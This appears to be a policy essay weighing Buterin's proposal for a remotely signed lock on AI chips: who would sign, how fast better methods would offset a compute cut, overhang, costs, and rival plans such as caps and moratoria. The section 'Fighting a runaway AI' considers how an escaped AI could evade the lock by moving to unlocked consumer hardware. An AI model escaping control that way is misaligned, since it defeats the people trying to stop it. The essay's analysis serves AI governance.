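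Accelerationists object to slowing AI at all. In 2026 Buterin debated one of them, Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and is the best-known voice of e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as quickly as possible. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from a16z crypto, lists a segment on whether to slow AI. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that delaying human-level AI by four years would be worthwhile but that four hundred would be unacceptable. He also questioned whether humanity can really choose the slower path, which is close to what his critic on X had told him.

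Alexander addresses the charge of tyranny in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He is defending Plan A, but much of his argument applies to Buterin's proposal. He compares AI chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax. American pharmacies and the factories that make those drugs register with the government and accept inspections, and this hasn't made most people less free. Chip factories are fewer and belong to larger companies, so regulating them should be easier. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to about the 95th among American industries for annoying regulation.

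He also thinks the rules would not apply to laptops and phones for years. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, the plan's options would include capping it or redesigning the chips so they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

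Some of his readers on Astral Codex Ten found this less reassuring than he did. One, who runs a home computer built from old server parts, feared having to register the next one. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal threshold, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would respond by widening the rules until they covered nearly every computer. Others answered that AI chips are already specialised enough to tell apart from gaming hardware, and that the law often sets arbitrary limits. One cited the number of rodent hairs that American regulators allow in apple butter.

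The worry about old server parts applies to Buterin's scheme too. A data-centre chip would keep its lock when a hobbyist bought it second-hand, so a pause would also stop some home computers. That is a minor drawback, but progress in ordinary computers is a more serious problem, because Buterin expects laptops to do in about five years what supercomputers do today. If governments defined industrial-scale hardware by a fixed speed, ordinary computers would eventually qualify. A threshold that rose with the best chips on the market would avoid this. One of Alexander's readers suggested something similar, a permanent gap between the most powerful systems and those that individuals may run.

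On surveillance, Buterin's proposal is much better than Plan A. According to the critique of Plan A, governments could tap data centres' connections and read nearly everything people ask AI systems to do. Buterin's chips would only need to receive a public message, the same one for everybody, and would not have to report who was using them or for what. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were but would have no reason to read anyone's conversations. The signing bodies could not single out a dissident or a disfavoured company. These limits are the best reply to the claim that the scheme contradicts d/acc, although the signing bodies would still have enormous power over everyone at once.

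### The signing bodies

Buterin requires the three signers to be "major international bodies", at least one of them not affiliated with a military. He names no candidates, and his wording would allow the other two to have military ties. The United States and China would probably each want one signer they could rely on, with a neutral third. Because all three must sign, each country would then have a veto over the world's compute, much like the mutual switch in Plan A. Requiring unanimity would at least avoid one problem raised in the critique of that plan, that neither country would want to give others a tie-breaking vote.

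The voting rules inside each body would matter as much as the choice of bodies. Suppose one signer were the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. If the council had to approve each weekly signature, any one of them could stop the world's data centres. If its staff signed automatically unless the council voted to stop, any one of the five could block the council from starting a pause. A technical agency would also have to choose whether to sign by default, and Buterin does not say which he wants.

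Buterin is also vague about the evidence that would justify a halt. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles and both sides know it, according to the critique of Plan A. Identifying an AI emergency would more likely depend on the judgement of experts, who often disagree. The critique quotes a scene in Plan A set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American ones want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach a deal. The plan's author replied that he would welcome a better procedure and that even this loose one would improve on the present. A dispute like this would be more dangerous under Buterin's scheme, because the signing bodies could not ban one kind of research without stopping everything else.

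A company that halts its own models can avoid most of these difficulties. It can judge the evidence, order the halt and decide when to resume, and it doesn't have to wait up to a week for a signature to lapse. But the halt binds only that company and depends on its willingness to stop. No company could overrule three international bodies, though they would be slower and more likely to disagree.

A government might try to capture or coerce a signing body instead. It would need to control only one of the three to cause a pause, but it would have to make all three keep signing to prevent one, which would be difficult if they were in different countries and answered to different members. This bias towards pausing is sensible if the main danger is runaway AI, but it also invites blackmail, especially by a country that depends little on AI chips.

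The same body could then prolong the pause indefinitely by withholding its signature. Buterin wants the cut to last one to two years, but nothing in his design restarts the chips after that. The designers could let any two signatures suffice once the chips had been off for two years. This would weaken the lock, since it would need a clock that owners could not move forward, and a country opposed to the pause might wait it out. But it would prevent one body from making the pause permanent, and governments might be more willing to join if they knew the chips could come back on.

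## Whether the pause would buy useful time

Even if governments built the switch and agreed to use it, AI developers would spend the pause learning to do more with the chips that still ran. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, forecasts AI progress using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer's methods get out of each calculation. A lab that lost nine-tenths of its chips but made its methods ten times as efficient would have as much effective compute as before.

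### How quickly better methods could offset the cut

If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, they make up for a *k*-fold cut in chips after ln *k* / ln *g* years. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency had been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, better methods would offset a tenfold cut in about 2.1 years and a hundredfold cut in about 4.2. If a two-year pause cut chips by 90 percent, effective compute would therefore be back at 90 percent of its old level by the end.

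Newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the gain at about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives figures between fourfold and eightfold, with wide margins of error. An eightfold annual gain would offset a tenfold cut in about 13 months.

The fastest figure comes from Epoch AI, which reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If training efficiency improved that fast, it would offset the two cuts in about 11 and 22 months. But the cost of using AI also falls when chips get cheaper or when developers train small models to imitate large ones, and neither makes it much easier to train a new frontier model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also cites a wide range of estimates, with prices falling from about threefold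 to a thousandfold a year, depending on the task and level of performance.

The tripling estimate does measure training efficiency, but it covers years in which labs had more chips every year and used many of them to test new methods. During a pause, labs would have far fewer chips for experiments.

### How much better methods depend on chips

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where past gains had come from. They removed recent improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest standard and 29 times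 as efficient at reaching a harder one, so its advantage grew with the amount of compute.

By their extrapolation, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help more at larger scales. If future advances are similar, a lab limited to a tenth of its chips would get less benefit from its best methods and might overlook new ones that pay off only in large models. The evidence is limited, though, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and the study covers only the initial stage of training.

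An AI's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, if research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. But they assume that only compute for experiments limits the search for better methods, and that more or cleverer researchers would make no difference.

The main dispute is over whether limiting compute would slow AI progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of compute may not matter until late in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, thinks much depends on whether the most important new methods show their benefits only when tested with a lot of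 compute. If researchers can recognise them in small experiments, a pause would slow research much less.

The estimate closest to Buterin's proposal comes from *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It finds that a tenfold cut in a company's research compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. It also explains why simply multiplying chips by efficiency is a mistake. A company that loses chips keeps the models it has already trained, but a better method improves only the training done after its discovery. Progress therefore slows tenfold at first and then partly recovers.

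With a sixfold slowdown, a two-year pause would contain about four months of ordinary progress, so the world would gain about 20 months. At the low end of the range, it would gain about 17. If the same relationships held for a hundredfold cut, progress would slow about 36-fold, and two years would bring about three weeks of ordinary progress. This result supports Buterin's proposal much more than the offset calculation does. But the model relies on a poll of AI researchers to estimate how much their work depends on experiments, and no leading lab has yet operated under a cut this large.

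### Labs with less compute

The closest thing to a real example is Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab that usually has a major release every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast by a company with an interest in the outcome, and Moonshot would still have whatever chips it could use at home. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers also make up for scarce chips by training on the output of American models. A worldwide pause would slow American model development too, so Moonshot would have less to copy and might slow down more than it expects.

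Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the disclosures, and each company could use only a limited share to make AI more capable. The company in their example initially uses 64 percent of its compute this way. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, but they published quickly and are not very confident in the details.

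Under the cap, the other 85 percent of a lab's compute could go to serving customers or safety research. Buterin's cut would stop most of that work too, and it wouldn't restrict how labs use their remaining chips. If a 90 percent cut left every lab with a tenth of its chips, a lab could put all of them into capabilities research. It would then have two-thirds as much compute for that research as the cap allows, and none for its customers. In the short run, that is a lot to give up for a modest extra slowdown.

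Over two years, Buterin's cut looks better than the cap, because the cap is a share of a growing total. If the company's compute doubled every 10 months, 15 percent of that compute would exceed what the company originally used for research after about 21 months. Under Buterin's scheme, new chips would also have the lock and would stay off.

Buterin's proposed cut would also delay dangerous capabilities much more than a pause in large training runs alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying a lab's main training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A government that wanted to stop training but keep AI services running might target the connections between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests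 replacing the fast links between server racks with ordinary ones about 4,000 times slower, since large training runs need far more communication between chips than running finished models does.

### Fighting a runaway AI

The offset calculation matters much less for the other use Buterin has in mind, a battle with an AI that has escaped human control. With a tenth of the chips, such an AI could run about a tenth as many copies of itself at the same speed. Even if efficiency rose 13-fold a year, it would rise only about 24 percent in a month. Humans can also think and organise without AI chips, so losing the same share of chips would probably hurt the AI more than it hurt them.

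The AI could move to hardware without locks, since a pause would leave consumer devices running. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That is a smaller gap than Buterin's estimate that laptops trail supercomputers by five years might suggest. Developers trained the open models in data centres, so a pause would slow their successors, but an escaped AI might already have a smaller version of itself that fits on home computers. Defenders would lose most of the AI they use to detect intrusions and repair software. Buterin's claim that the cut could "easily" decide the battle is therefore too strong. It is plausible if the AI is still confined to locked data centres when the chips stop, which may be up to a week after the decision to stop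 them.

### When the chips come back

Critics of pauses worry about overhang, the stock of unused chips and methods that could cause a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, which would restrain software while the number of chips grew. Under Plan A, the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks.

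Buterin's pause is shorter, so the overhang would be smaller. If factories kept up the 10-month doubling rate, there would be 2.3 times as many chips after one year and 5.3 times as many after two. By the same estimate, a year-long explosion would shrink to about seven months after a one-year pause and about four months after a two-year one. Labs would also have a backlog of ideas to try. The world would lose some of the time it had gained at the most dangerous stage.

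Factories might not keep up that rate, because few customers would want chips they could not turn on. But a company that expected the pause to end in a year might stockpile them. Governments could prevent this by halting production during the pause. Instead of Plan A, Forethought leans towards a similar approach, in which countries would stop adding hardware and let software advance slowly.

Governments could also restart the chips in stages, but under Buterin's design the weekly message would restart them all at once. Chips that could run at reduced speed would allow a gradual restart. Overhang is a good reason to change his design, but a weak reason to reject a short pause.

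### Too short or too late

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. He was replying to Dario Amodei, who still opposes a pause and believes companies can build AI safely. Larsen and Dean also think a one-year delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover, but they would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

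Buterin's "wartime mode" is only a partial answer. Urgency can bring money and people to a problem, but it cannot guarantee a solution in two years. Extending the pause would help less and less as methods and ordinary computers improved. Larsen and Dean's proposed use for the time seems more realistic, and it fits Buterin's own description of the pause as a stopgap. Governments that had just switched off most of the world's AI chips would have an unusually strong reason to negotiate.

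The best moment for a pause is also hard to judge. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing down is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, because by then the risk is higher and the AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Buterin's switch could be saved for that stage, whereas a fixed cap gains most of its time earlier. But the switch would also turn off most of the AI systems that could help with the research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* objects that pauses do not maximise the time spent at the critical levels of capability, and favours limits on research compute.

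A pause that started too late would lose most of its benefit. A commenter on the post about a tenfold cut had used similar methods to model attacks that destroyed 90 percent of the leading lab's compute and damaged the AI supply chain. In the model, early attacks delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but attacks just before a lab finished training it delayed it by only six months.

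David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, calls for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, without waiting for a warning. He and his co-authors would halt production of chips that can train AI and instead build "inference-only" chips, which can run only approved models. They calculate that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. With inference-only chips, people could keep using AI, and any stolen chips would be useless for training. But if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, these chips would keep running it, whereas Buterin's lock would stop it.

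The strongest advantage of Krueger's moratorium is that it would start now. Buterin's switch would probably take five to seven years to cover 90 percent of compute, so it would not be ready if dangerous AI arrived sooner. The moratorium would also avoid arguments about whether an emergency had begun. But it would burden everyone immediately, even if superintelligence is still decades away, which Buterin considers possible. Someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years should prefer Krueger's approach or a cap on research, while Buterin's makes more sense on a longer timeline.

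### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasises what people lose by waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance, so if superintelligence could provide one, people might reasonably accept a substantial risk to get it sooner. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about all the future generations lost to extinction would accept much less risk.

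In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This is closer to Buterin's plan than to Krueger's. But Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and he has said in interviews that fear might prevent advanced AI from ever being built. Buterin's design is vulnerable to this because any one of the three signing bodies could keep the chips off indefinitely.

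The pause would also do great harm immediately. More than a billion people use AI, and cutting computing power by 90 to 99 percent would end most of the services they rely on, often with a few days' notice. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so turning it off would save its owner little. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Without customers, AI companies could not keep paying such bills for long, and some would probably fail unless governments supported them.

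Averting a catastrophe that threatened everyone would justify these losses, but a false alarm would not, so the signing bodies would probably wait for overwhelming evidence. By then, the pause might gain only a few months. A measure that kept customer services running would be easier to use early.

### What people could finish in a year or two

Two of the defences Buterin wants would be hard to complete during a pause. Protecting people from manipulation has no obvious finishing point. Companies could repair many of the worst flaws in important software, but they would have much less help from AI, which Buterin lists among the tools that speed up defensive work. Safety researchers could still develop theories and study small models, but they would have to stop most experiments on the largest ones.

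Defence against engineered plagues is more promising. Buterin imagines a city in 2042 using wastewater monitoring, air filters, pocket air testers and masks to contain a new virus while hospitals prepare to make a vaccine from published instructions. The testers and the vaccine need more research, but filters, masks and wastewater monitoring already exist. Governments could install or stockpile much of this equipment in two years without AI chips, and they could start now without waiting for a pause.
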